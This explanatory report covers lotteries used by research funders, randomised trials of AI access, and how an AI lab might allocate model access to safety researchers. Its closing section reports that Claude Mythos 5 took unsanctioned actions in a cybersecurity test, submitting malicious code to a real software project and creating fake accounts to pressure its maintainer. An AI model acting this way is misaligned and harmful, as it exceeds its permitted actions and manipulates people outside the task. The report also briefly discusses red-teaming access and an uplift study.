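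## What happened when research funders drew lots

In 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council became the first major government funder to draw lots for grants. Foundations, academies and universities in Europe have followed. Their experience is a useful check on the models, but most changed the rules for all applicants at once, so they had no comparison group.

At every funder described here, experts review applications before or after the draw. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* calls complete lotteries rare, and every funder that CoARA lists as a case combines a draw with review.

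Partial lotteries have spread further than some accounts suggest. UKRI now draws lots for supercomputer time, and one of its councils had already tried a draw for environmental research grants, although *Alternative models* counted UKRI among the funders that had explored partial lotteries without adopting one. Goldberg and colleagues list the European Research Council as a user, but other sources disagree. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* (Barnett, 2025) names about 15 organisations that have used a lottery, from the Wellcome Trust to small statistical societies.

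### New Zealand's yes-or-no test

The Explorer Grant gives NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) for up to two years to health research ideas that are too untested for the council's ordinary grants. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. Applicants send six pages, and the reviewers don't see their names. Three panel members each decide whether the idea could transform its field and whether it is viable. If at least two approve it, the application enters the draw. A spreadsheet gives each entry a random number, and the council funds entries from the lowest number up until the money runs out.

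| Round | Applications | Rejected by the panel | Lost the draw | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 14 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 2 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 394 | 308 | 30 | 56 |

The panels rejected 91% of the unsuccessful applications, and the rest lost in the draw. No applications lost in the draw in 2016 or 2018, because the panels had passed only as many as the council could fund. The scheme was closest to a real lottery in its first round, when 17 applications competed for three grants.

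Reviewers can prevent a threshold lottery, deliberately or not, by passing so few applications that there are places for all of them. An AI lab that wants chance to play a real part could write down its minimum standard in advance and not tell reviewers how many places there are.

### Smaller draws in Germany, Switzerland, Austria and Leeds

In 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation introduced a draw for Experiment!, a programme for bold research ideas. According to *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding*, the foundation chose 30 to 50 projects a year from about 500 applications. Luebber and colleagues describe the draw as a tie-break at the end of the process, but Goldberg and colleagues count it as a threshold lottery.

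Women submitted one in six of the approved proposals before 2017 and one in four with the draw, which the Volkswagen Foundation says matched their share of applicants. If women were already a quarter of applicants before 2017, they had been doing worse than men in the old selection. If they were a sixth, the rise came from a change in who applied. The foundation also says that women's participation grew in the programme's last rounds.

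Reviews still decide almost all applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation. Under the foundation's own model, only six of the 353 proposals in its 2020 data would have lost in a draw.

The Austrian Science Fund uses partial randomisation in 1000 Ideas, its seed funding for science, according to SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age*. In *The British Academy is trialling a new, fairer method* (2022), which announced the academy's own lottery, Swain called the Austrian, Swiss and New Zealand trials successful so far and said that applicants and staff had responded well. Their response does not show that the funders chose better research.

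*Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) describes how the University of Leeds used a draw in 2023 to share out money for improving its research culture. Pairs of reviewers judged 26 new applications against six yes-or-no criteria. Six applications met all six and won outright, 14 failed, and six missed just one criterion and went into a draw to fund one of them.

Leeds planned to check the result for diversity and repeat the draw if it favoured a privileged group. It did not need to repeat the draw, but this is a bad rule to copy, because applicants can't be sure that chance decided if organisers may reject a result they dislike. A lab that wants a balanced group of winners can instead set aside places for each group before the draw.

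### The British Academy trial

The largest of these trials is at the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. Its Small Research Grants pay up to £10,000 towards the expenses of a project lasting up to two years. In 2022 the Academy replaced its usual ranking with a threshold lottery for a trial of six rounds over three years, which it has since extended to 2028.

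Under the British Academy's current rules, *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026* (2026), Fellows first decide whether an application is good enough on five points: the quality and interest of the proposal, the applicant's ability to carry it out, the method, the timetable and the costs. Every application that passes all five enters the draw with the same chance. Applicants don't need a university post, but they must have a doctorate or equivalent experience. Each person may take part in only one application per round.

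Applicants may resubmit an unsuccessful proposal once. If it passed the threshold but lost the draw, they can resubmit it unchanged, though it must pass review again. After the 2026 round, they must skip at least one round before resubmitting.

Demand has grown sharply from about 600 applications a round before the trial. The British Academy (2025) reported that the first two rounds under the lottery drew 1,702 applications in total, and that a single round in 2025 drew 1,200, of which 212 won. In the 2025–26 round, 244 of more than 1,200 applications won, which the British Academy gives as a 19% success rate.

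About 60% of applications have passed the threshold in each round, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the round with 212 winners, that would put 720 applications in the draw, each with a 29% chance. Reviewers would have rejected 480 applications and another 508 would have lost the draw, so chance decided far more outcomes at the British Academy than in New Zealand. An applicant who passes review in two rounds with these odds has about a 50% chance of winning at least once.

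Of the funding schemes, these grants are the most similar to API credits because they are small and capped, and many more people qualify than can win. The British Academy thinks the method suits large numbers of small awards for exploratory work. It has also used it for seed funding for early-career researchers but has no plans to extend it further, according to its *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grants Frequently Asked Questions*. The Academy's experience is a weaker guide to allocating places on a supervised programme or access to restricted models, where each award costs the lab more and a bad choice does more damage.

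### Who applied and who won

The Academy has reported that its winners have been more diverse since the lottery began. This is partly because the mix of applicants also changed. The first two rows of the table use the Academy's figures from April 2025. The third uses figures for the first four rounds, which the Academy gave to Times Higher Education for *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

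| Researchers | Share of applications, before | Share of applications, after | Share of awards, before | Share of awards, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 19% | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| All non-white | 25% | 35% | 19% | 34% |

Asian researchers' share of awards rose by six points from 11%. If the ratio of their share of awards to their share of applications had not changed, the increase in applications alone would have raised their share of awards to about 16%. So about five of the six points came from who applied and one from how the Academy chose. For all non-white researchers, by the same calculation, about half of the 15-point rise came from applications and half from selection. The rounded figures for Black researchers are too small to divide this way.

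The published figures may not all count the same people. The British Academy's *'Promising' results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported that 27% of winners came from minority backgrounds after the first year, up from 18%. If the first and second years were similar in size, the second-year share would have had to be about 41% to bring the two-year share to 34%. Luck in the draw is unlikely to explain so large a jump.

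The mix of institutions winning awards changed little. Researchers from outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, and independent scholars, won 85% of awards before the trial and 87% after it. The Academy says applications from outside those three cities did not change, presumably as a share of the total. If so, the two-point rise may be due to selection or to chance. Some universities won their first grants under the scheme, but this is also to be expected when many more people apply.

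Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke, two health researchers who have studied funding lotteries for years, are evaluating the trial for the Academy. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), the last of whom works for the Academy, report the first results on applicants in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...?* They found about 500 more applicants a year. Numbers rose in every demographic group they examined, and at both older research-intensive universities and others. The increase was disproportionately large among Asian researchers, while white researchers made up a smaller share of applicants than before.

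Simply comparing the years before and after 2022 can't show that the lottery caused this, because other things changed at the same time. The grants pay for travel and workshops, which the pandemic had restricted until shortly before the trial. University budgets have come under pressure, as the British Academy's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2025* (2026) notes, and a researcher whose department has stopped paying for archive visits has more reason to apply for £10,000. Announcing an unusual lottery also gave the scheme a lot of publicity.

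Thomas and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing the scheme with two Academy fellowships that kept their old selection rules. If Asian researchers' share of applications had risen by six percentage points in the small grants and by two in the fellowships, they would have attributed the four-point difference to the lottery. This comparison removes any influence that affected all three schemes equally, but not one that affected only small grants, such as the loss of departmental travel money. They studied who applied, so their results don't show whether the draw changed who won.

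Hetan Shah, the Academy's chief executive, told Times Higher Education that people who had previously ruled themselves out were now applying. That explanation is plausible, and it may be the trial's most useful result for an AI lab, because announcing a lottery might attract safety researchers who assume a company will prefer people it knows.

The Academy could find out how the draw changes who is selected by asking reviewers to rank the applications that pass, keeping the ranking secret and then drawing lots. It could then compare the winners with the applicants the reviewers would have picked in the same round. Ranking would take reviewers time, so a lab allocating model access might do it for one round in four. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2024) sketches a larger experiment for a British health programme. It would compare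 the usual committee decisions with a lottery among proposals that outside reviewers judged fundable, and measure how much patients eventually benefited from each.

### Germany's draw before review

The German fund for university teaching held its draw before anyone wrote a full proposal. Luebber and colleagues compared the fund's two lottery years with 2022, when it used a queue.

| Year | Rule before peer review | Women among applicants | Women among winners |
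|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First come, first served | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| 2023 | Lottery | 44.7% | 46.6% |
| 2024 | Lottery | 45.1% | 47.4% |

The increase in women's share of applicants is fairly clear, but the increase in their share of winners is less so. In 2022 women won about 89 of 234 grants, six or seven fewer than expected from their share of applicants. In 2024 they won about 72 of 152, three or four more than expected. Luebber and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and the result for winners was just statistically significant. It would not have reached the usual threshold in a two-sided test, which also allows for a decrease.

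The fund also changed its reviewing, from one academic and one student per proposal in 2022 to two academics and one student afterwards. The earlier queue had its own biases too. The comparison therefore suggests that a lottery attracts more women than a queue does. It gives little evidence of how a lottery would compare with an ordinary deadline and peer review.

To estimate the lottery's savings, Luebber and colleagues asked applicants how likely they would have been to write a full proposal if there had been no lottery. From the answers, they estimated that ordinary peer review would have cost €13.13 million in people's time, or 26% of the €50 million on offer. The lottery process cost €4.19 million, or 8%. Only about one in six applicants answered the survey, and keen applicants may have been more likely to reply. Even so, if costs rise in line with the number of proposals, the lottery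 would have been cheaper as long as at least about a third of the estimated number of people had applied under peer review.

Critics worry that this method will reject brilliant ideas before anyone has read them. Sören Krach, who worked on the study, acknowledged the risk in Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'* (2025). The risk is large, since if 152 of the 5,792 eligible ideas in 2024 were outstanding, the draw would have let through about 13 of them. Finn Luebber replied that there is hardly any evidence that another system would find more. Peer review of every application probably would find more, because reviewers do much better than chance on a full range of applications, but it would cost three times as much.

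Reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected. But Luebber and colleagues could not assess the quality themselves because the fund did not let them read the full texts. Denmark's Villum Foundation now uses a very similar procedure.

### What applicants and reviewers thought

Liu and colleagues surveyed people who had applied for Explorer Grants, and 126 of 325 replied. Of those who replied, 63% found the lottery acceptable for these grants, 25% found it unacceptable, and the rest were unsure. Fewer supported using a lottery for other kinds of grant, with 40% in favour and 37% against.

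Applicants' answers depended partly on their own results. Among those who applied from 2013 to 2018 and knew their result, 78% of winners accepted the lottery, compared with 44% of those the panel had rejected. Winners were also much more likely to reply. If respondents were typical of their groups, support among all these applicants would have been about 50%, not the 55% found among respondents. The 2019 applicants replied before hearing their results, and 37 of 50 (74%) accepted the lottery. Their answers are probably the better guide to what people think of the rule itself, although the sample is small. Only five people who had lost the draw replied, too few to show how losing by chance affects opinion.

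Several supporters backed the lottery on the condition that the applications in the draw were truly of equal merit. Ten people suggested funding the outstanding applications first and drawing lots among the rest. These applicants wanted a rule closer to the Swiss one than to the one they had applied under.

Just under 50% of the German applicants preferred a lottery followed by review, and 48% preferred ordinary review. On workload, 84% favoured the lottery, but only 35% did so on fairness and 25% on the quality of the winning projects. Only a third thought the lottery gave them a better chance, although the survey had described two processes with the same overall success rate of about 4%. Many applicants evidently expected to do better than average under ordinary review. The reviewers were also split, 49 to 45 in favour of the lottery.

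At Leeds, seven of the 12 applicants who replied said the draw had not affected their decision to apply, and three said it had put them off. One had almost not applied. Another asked which AI model had carried out the randomisation and how biased it might be. The university had used a short script to put the numbers one to six in random order. An AI company would face more suspicion of this kind, and could reduce it by letting an outside body make the draw in public.

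All these surveys missed people who disliked the lottery so much that they never applied, but application numbers suggest there were few of them. Entries to the German fund rose from 4,918 in the first lottery year to 6,033 in the second, and the British Academy's entries doubled.

### Prestige, feedback and reviewers' work

Winning a competitive grant helps a researcher's career partly because experts chose the project, and a lottery could weaken that signal. The trials provide only indirect evidence on whether it does. In a threshold lottery, winners and losers can both still say that experts approved their work. Shah reported, on what he described as anecdotal evidence, that early-career researchers found it easier to tell their departments that they had passed the quality test and missed out in the draw. Davies and Ingram raise the related problem that universities often judge departments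 by their grant income, part of which now depends openly on luck.

Prestige matters to funders as well. Casadevall and Fang argued in *Reply to "Funding by Lottery"* (2016) that lotteries face a major political obstacle because government agencies don't like to admit that peer review can't rank applications reliably. CoARA reports that reviewers can feel they have failed when they leave the final choice to chance. It advises funders to start with small calls and be open about the limits of review.

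Despite fears, applicants have mostly not lost feedback under lotteries. The British Academy gave unsuccessful applicants no feedback before the trial, according to Swain. It now tells them which of the five criteria they failed, or that they passed and lost the draw, though it won't discuss the decision. New Zealand's council tells applicants whether the panel declined them or found them fundable. Even this brief feedback helps applicants decide whether to rewrite a proposal, since those who failed on method have reason to and those who only lost the draw don't. Unsuccessful AI for Science applicants, who get no individual reply, would learn more from either system.

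Reviewers still have to decide which applications meet the threshold, and the results for their workload are more disappointing. The British Academy hoped to reduce it, but applications doubled, so each review would have to take half as long just to keep the total the same. Leeds used 14 reviewers instead of 20, partly because it assigned two to each application instead of three. All 14 finished their reviews, while three reviewers had not the year before.

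Applicants did not save much time either. In New Zealand, 75% said the lottery made no difference to how long they spent preparing, and 16% said they spent less. The typical application took about ten days. Liu and colleagues think this is because applicants still had to convince a panel before entering the draw. This only partly fits the contest model, in which people stop polishing their applications once they expect to pass. Applicants who don't know exactly where the standard lies have reason to keep polishing, and in New Zealand nearly four in five applications failed to meet it.

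A lottery might also attract weak or half-hearted applicants, which is one of the objections Barnett lists. The British Academy's pass rate stayed at around 60% as its applications increased, so quality shows no obvious sign of falling, though reviewers could have lowered their standards as the pool grew. A lab whose form takes ten minutes can't count on the same result, because the Academy asks for a full proposal, a statement from an outside referee and approval from the applicant's institution. For independent scholars, Academy staff do the institution's checks.

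## What randomised awards can measure

So far, funding lotteries have mostly provided evidence about who applies and who wins. A draw also lets a funder measure whether winning changes what researchers achieve.

Merit review makes the effect of free access very hard to measure. Suppose reviewers choose 100 of the lab's 1,000 applicants. Of those 100, 45% would have produced a useful result without free access, compared with 28% of the rest. Even if the access makes no difference, the winners will do better by 17 percentage points, and the lab may wrongly credit its programme for the gap.

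People who choose to use AI also differ from those who don't. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 researchers, a fifth of whom regularly used AI tools that write and run analysis code. These users had posted about 75% more working papers in six months than others in the same discipline at the same career stage. Anthropic warns that the users may have been more productive to begin with.

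Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared British award winners with unsuccessful applicants who were weighted to resemble them. It found no clear effect on publications or citations, but a large one on later research income. The award may have helped winners raise money, or later funders may have noticed the same promise the first reviewers saw.

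If the lab draws 100 winners from 400 applicants who passed review, the 300 losers show what the winners would probably have done without the award. The lab has to leave anyone reviewers accepted or rejected outright out of this comparison. A tie-break lottery might therefore leave only 30 winners and 60 losers to compare, all borderline cases. If the chance of winning varies with the review score, the lab should compare winners and losers who had the same chance.

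### The New Zealand result

Barnett lists "a perfect randomised trial of funding" among the benefits of lotteries. New Zealand's Explorer Grants provided the first such trial in medical research. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years and compared those who won the draw with those who reached it and lost.

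| Outcome | Winners' rate divided by losers' rate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers and collected 6% more citations, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The plausible range for the grant's effect on publications runs from a cut of a third to an increase of 39%. An increase of half is therefore unlikely, but the results are consistent with both no effect and an increase of a quarter.

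Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept, according to HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford. The width of the interval suggests that winning would have had to raise publications by about 70% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a 20% rise with the same reliability would have taken about 720 researchers.

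The British Academy puts roughly that many applications into the draw in a single round, though its grants are much smaller. It extended its lottery partly because the first three years were too short to measure the research the grants produced.

Even a large trial measures only the effect of winning one award. Losing applicants may find money elsewhere and do the same project. The award then made little difference, even though the project needed the money.

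### Trials of AI access among researchers

The trial most like a lottery for AI access was still running at MIT in May 2026. Lyttelton and Wilmers recruited social scientists who work with quantitative data, from third-year doctoral students to full professors. They offered a random half two months of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave the others gift cards. Anthropic donated the accounts and co-funds the trial with the Gates Foundation. Its survey of 1,260 researchers was the starting point for the study. Follow-up surveys three and six months after the start can count new projects but will be too early for most journal publications.

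Another trial, at KU Leuven and the London School of Economics, gives young economists an AI tool that comments on their papers. In January 2026, *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla, 2026) listed a target of 128 participants. By April the target had risen to 504 and the start date was set for 11 May, according to the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists record trials in advance. The control group gets the tool after 12 months, so the trial can compare economists with and without it for one year.

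The researchers need only 126 people to detect a moderate average effect, but 504 to detect an equally large difference between the effects on doctoral students and junior economists. An AI lab testing whether access helps independent researchers more than university staff would likewise need about four times as many people as it would to detect an average effect of the same size.

The largest finished trial tested AI feedback rather than access to a model. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomly selected half of 31,020 preprints, which are papers posted before journal review, and emailed their authors AI-written comments. Over the next month, the comments raised the number of revisions by 12.55%, from about 4 per 100 papers to 4.5. A trial with a few hundred papers would almost certainly have missed such a small change. The control group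 received no email, so a simple reminder might have had some of the same effect.

Other trials have used short exercises. In the AI Replication Games of 2024, about 290 researchers worked in teams for seven hours to reproduce published results and look for errors, either without AI, with ChatGPT's help, or only through ChatGPT. *AI Usage in Research and Attitudes Towards AI* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) describes a follow-up survey on whether taking part changed the researchers' later use of AI. Ratkovic, Gschwend and colleagues ran a three-day trial of GPT-4 with only 22 social scientists (*Harnessing GPT for Enhanced Academic Writing*, 2025).

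Huang, Long and Pi (2025, *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*) planned to have 400 students write research proposals, with AI allowed for some and banned for others. When they registered the trial in October 2025, it was still in development, and they expected to finish it that December. They had not yet decided how to score novelty, so they could still choose a measure after seeing the proposals.

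Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company also gave an AI coding assistant to a random subset of their software developers. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined the data on 4,867 developers and found that the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a plausible range of about 6% to 46%. Companies can evidently run such trials as part of their ordinary business, but even thousands of participants may not give a precise estimate.

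### The biology trial

The most carefully controlled of these access trials involved novices instead of professional researchers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped 153 people with little laboratory experience carry out tasks that model the making of a virus. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 77 participants could use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

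An AI lab could copy three precautions from this study. An independent statistician made the draw using random numbers that a US government agency publishes, at times fixed in advance. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed them before testing, so the staff who judged them did not know which group they came from. The 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions stayed in the results and counted as failures.

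Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). When planning the trial, the researchers had expected 40.4% to complete it with AI and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

Results on smaller steps were more informative. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned analysis.

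The trial is also a poor guide to what AI can do now, because the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those the novices used. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of how AI affects human performance. One complained that people often treat a result about today's users as if it showed how well users will do after several years of practice.

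### Designing an access trial for safety research

A lab could turn an ordinary round of awards into a randomised trial. It would remove applicants below a minimum standard and ask the rest to agree to follow-up. Before the draw, it would publish which outcomes it planned to measure, when, and how it would analyse them. An outside body should make the draw and hold the data, because the lab has an interest in showing that its access is valuable.

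Losers have less reason than winners to answer surveys, so the lab could pay them or promise them access a year later. But the promise may lead some losers to postpone their experiments until they get access, which would make the award look more effective than it is.

The lab also needs to keep the model fixed. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed had seen a model start refusing more requests partway through a project. If every winner gets an update on the same day, the comparison with losers is still fair, but it measures the effect of access to a changing model.

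Collaborators are a bigger problem in a field as small as AI safety. If a winner runs experiments for a colleague who lost, both benefit and the measured difference between winners and losers shrinks. The lab can ask applicants to name their close collaborators, then enter each group in the draw as a unit. Drawing groups requires more people, because members of a group tend to succeed or fail together. With groups of three and a correlation of 0.3 between members' results, the trial would need 1.6 times as many people as one that draws individuals.

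Even with grouping, losers can read what winners publish. A winner who releases a good new test may help the whole field, and the trial will then understate the value of access because the losers have improved too.

Some losers will buy access themselves. The lab should still count them as losers. They are probably among the keenest researchers, so removing them would make the remaining losers look weaker. A rule against buying would create a different bias. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, began a trial with software developers in August 2025 and found that many refused to join because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks this made its estimate of the benefit too low. The lab can instead let losers use whatever they like and record what they used.

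A lab could also compare levels of access. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a trial that ended in August 2026, in which staff at an Indian technology firm worked with no AI, a weaker model, or a choice of weaker and stronger models. A lab could give $500 in credits to safety researchers who lost a draw for $10,000 in credits, which would show whether the larger award was worth the extra money.

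### How many people it takes

Suppose that 30% of researchers would produce a usable result without the award and 40% with it. By convention, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and at most a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. The number of people needed in each group is then about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. With 0.3 and 0.4, this gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 350 people per group.

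| Success without the award | Success with it | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 90 |
| 30% | 40% | 350 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,370 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |

With 100 winners and 300 losers, the lab would have a little over a 40% chance of detecting the rise from 30% to 40%. If it held a full lottery and followed all 900 losers, that chance would increase only to about 50%, because the number of winners would still be small. Combining three rounds of 100 winners and 300 losers each would bring it to almost 90%, if access helped about as much in each round.

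The effect of access is much harder to measure when losers buy it themselves. If 30% of losers buy access and 90% of winners use their award, the success rates become 33% for losers and 39% for winners, and the trial needs about 1,000 people per group instead of 350. Losers can't buy access to a restricted model, but such a model usually has far fewer places.

Large subscription programmes have enough people for a randomised comparison. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that companies often release products in stages anyway and could learn a lot by coordinating with academics. If OpenAI admitted qualified applicants in random order as it expanded from 10,000 places towards 100,000, it could compare those admitted early with those still waiting, without reducing the number of places.

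### Better outcomes than paper counts

Paper counts are an especially poor measure for a trial of AI access, because AI can help people write more papers without improving the research. A safety programme could count confirmed flaws instead. Researchers would report ways to make a model behave dangerously, and an independent team would try to reproduce each one and grade its severity on a scale fixed in advance, so that one serious flaw counted for more than ten trivial ones. Flaws reported privately to developers should count as much as those published in papers.

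If only winners can use the model, only they can find its flaws. A trial that counted flaws in that model alone would favour the winners even if the losers found equally serious flaws in other models. To measure how access affects a researcher's output, the lab should count confirmed flaws in any model.

For research that doesn't look for flaws, the lab could ask another team to repeat a random sample of the experiments from both groups and count the findings that hold up. Experts could also rate finished projects without knowing who had won. They might guess from the model's name, so the lab should remove it wherever the work still makes sense without it.

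Automatic scoring is cheaper but riskier. The Leuven trial will score participants' papers with the AI tool under test, though only as a secondary measure. People who have spent a year following the tool's advice will probably score well with it, and according to the trial's registration, the score measures compliance, not scientific validity. A lab that awards access to a model by lottery therefore shouldn't use the same model to grade applicants' safety research.

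Serious flaws may be too rare to use as the only outcome. The biology trial showed that intermediate steps can reveal progress when few people finish. The lab could also record whether each researcher ran the planned experiment, released the code and got a result that others could repeat.

### Comparing a lottery with merit review

A trial can show that access helps without showing that a lottery is the best way to allocate it. To compare a lottery with merit review, a lab could randomly split the 400 applicants who passed in half. Experts would choose the best 50 from one half, and a draw would choose 50 from the other. Detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 40% among the winners would take about seven such rounds.

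Trials of access to AI models could produce results sooner than trials of research grants, because many experiments with AI models take months. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* estimates that its proposed trial at a British health programme would need 660 applications under each allocation rule. Allocating the awards would take over seven years, and the final results would arrive in about year 17. The trial might cost about £1 million, excluding the grants.

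Comparing winners' results can still mislead, because reviewers may choose people who would have succeeded anyway. If reviewers scored the applications in secret before a draw, the lab could measure separately how much access helped high and low scorers. The table gives an invented example in which each group makes up half of the draw.

| Applicants | Success with access | Success without access | Gain |
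|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Low scorers | 40% | 25% | 15 points |

If merit review gave all 100 places to high scorers, 50 winners would succeed, compared with about 45 under a lottery. But access would have caused only 10 of the successes under merit review, compared with 12 or 13 under the lottery. The lottery would therefore add more research, even though fewer of its winners would succeed. Real figures could just as easily favour merit review, if the strongest researchers made the best use of access.

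Detecting the five-point difference between the two gains would take about 2,900 people in each of the table's four groups, or 11,500 altogether. A lab with a few hundred applicants could detect only a very large difference.

Some comparisons between merit review and a lottery need no new awards. If a panel has chosen 100 winners from 400 applicants, the lab can calculate how many women, independent researchers or newcomers a draw would have chosen on average. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* calls this a shadow experiment. It shows how the rule affects selection among the people who applied, but not how a different rule would change who applies or how long they spend on their applications.

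To measure time spent applying, the lab would have to randomise people before they write anything. It could ask them to register interest in two sentences, then send half a full proposal form for merit review and the other half a one-hour form for a draw, with the same number of places for each half. It would record the hours and results of everyone who registered, including those who gave up. Any effect on results would be hard to detect because most people in both halves would get no access, but a difference between 40 hours and one would be obvious with a few dozen people.

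## When the company being studied controls access

People who compare lotteries with merit review usually assume that the organiser wants the most useful research. A company that gives safety researchers access to its own model also has a reputation to protect. If a team shows how to make the model help with a cyberattack, the research has succeeded, but customers and regulators may trust the company less.

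This conflict of interest can affect staff's choices even when they act in good faith. They may prefer researchers who were easy to work with last time, and researchers who publish awkward findings may not have been. Like ordinary reviewer bias, this preference would affect who gets to do research, but it could also keep the public from learning about problems that the company's critics would have found.

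The company still has influence over researchers after it selects them. It decides how much access they get, whether it can read a paper before publication, and who gets access again. A researcher who hopes to apply again may soften a conclusion, and outsiders would not notice.

### Facebook and its outside researchers

Researchers first met this problem on social media. The Ad Observatory at New York University studied political advertising on Facebook with a browser add-on that volunteers installed. The add-on copied the ads Facebook showed them and the reasons Facebook gave for showing them. In October 2020, Facebook told the team to stop. In August 2021, it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut them off from the company's official research tools.

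Facebook said that the add-on collected data without permission and that a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission required the company to enforce its rules. Two days later, a commission official wrote to Facebook that the order did not stop it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

The case shows that a company can disrupt several studies at once by closing a few accounts. It is weaker evidence about Facebook's motive, because the add-on broke the company's terms and the Cambridge Analytica scandal had given it reason to worry about outsiders collecting data.

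Facebook, now called Meta, gave a different group much deeper access to study the 2020 US election. Seventeen academics worked with company staff on experiments that changed what consenting users saw. The academics had the final say over the text of the papers, and Meta could not block a finding merely because it disliked it. Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism, watched the project as its independent rapporteur and assessed it in *Independence by permission* (2023).

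Wagner found the research rigorous and trustworthy, but did not think it should be a model for later collaborations, because the academics' independence depended on Meta's permission. Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew how the company's systems worked. The academics could not ask for data they did not know existed, and Meta had little reason to tell them everything.

Both cases have parallels in AI research. A safety researcher whose account is closed can lose access to a model for every project. A researcher with generous access may still not know about an internal version or a hidden filter that would change the results.

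### Suspensions and favourites in AI research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that AI companies' terms of service discourage independent safety research. The terms forbid much of what red-teamers have to do, so researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. Reid Southen, a film artist, lost his account with the image generator Midjourney after showing that it could produce near-copies of film stills. He opened two more accounts and lost those too.

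Longpre and colleagues did not think that companies' own researcher programmes solved the problem, because a company can favour applicants who share its outlook. Mozilla examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and similarly found that control over access lets them favour research that fits their priorities or threatens their business less. The developers involved outsiders in testing before release mostly where the work matched risks they already cared about. Few had an adequate appeals process for suspended researchers.

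These findings describe what companies are able to do, but not how often they turn people away for being critical. Individual stories can't show that either. If ten known critics applied to a programme that accepts one applicant in ten, all ten would be rejected about 35% of the time even without bias. Outsiders would need the numbers of applications and refusals to see a pattern, and the main programmes don't publish them. Publicised cases may also be unusual, because closed accounts make news and refusals or uneventful collaborations rarely do.

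### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, tests leading models before release. Companies take part voluntarily. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given AISI unusually deep access. Anthropic said in 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and that their findings had led it to change its defences.

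On 4 August 2026 AISI published a finding that was bad for Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

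Four weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. This was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to the Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable US organisations did get access.

Anthropic has not publicly explained why it left AISI out. It announced only that the model was available to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to include more partners at home and abroad (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

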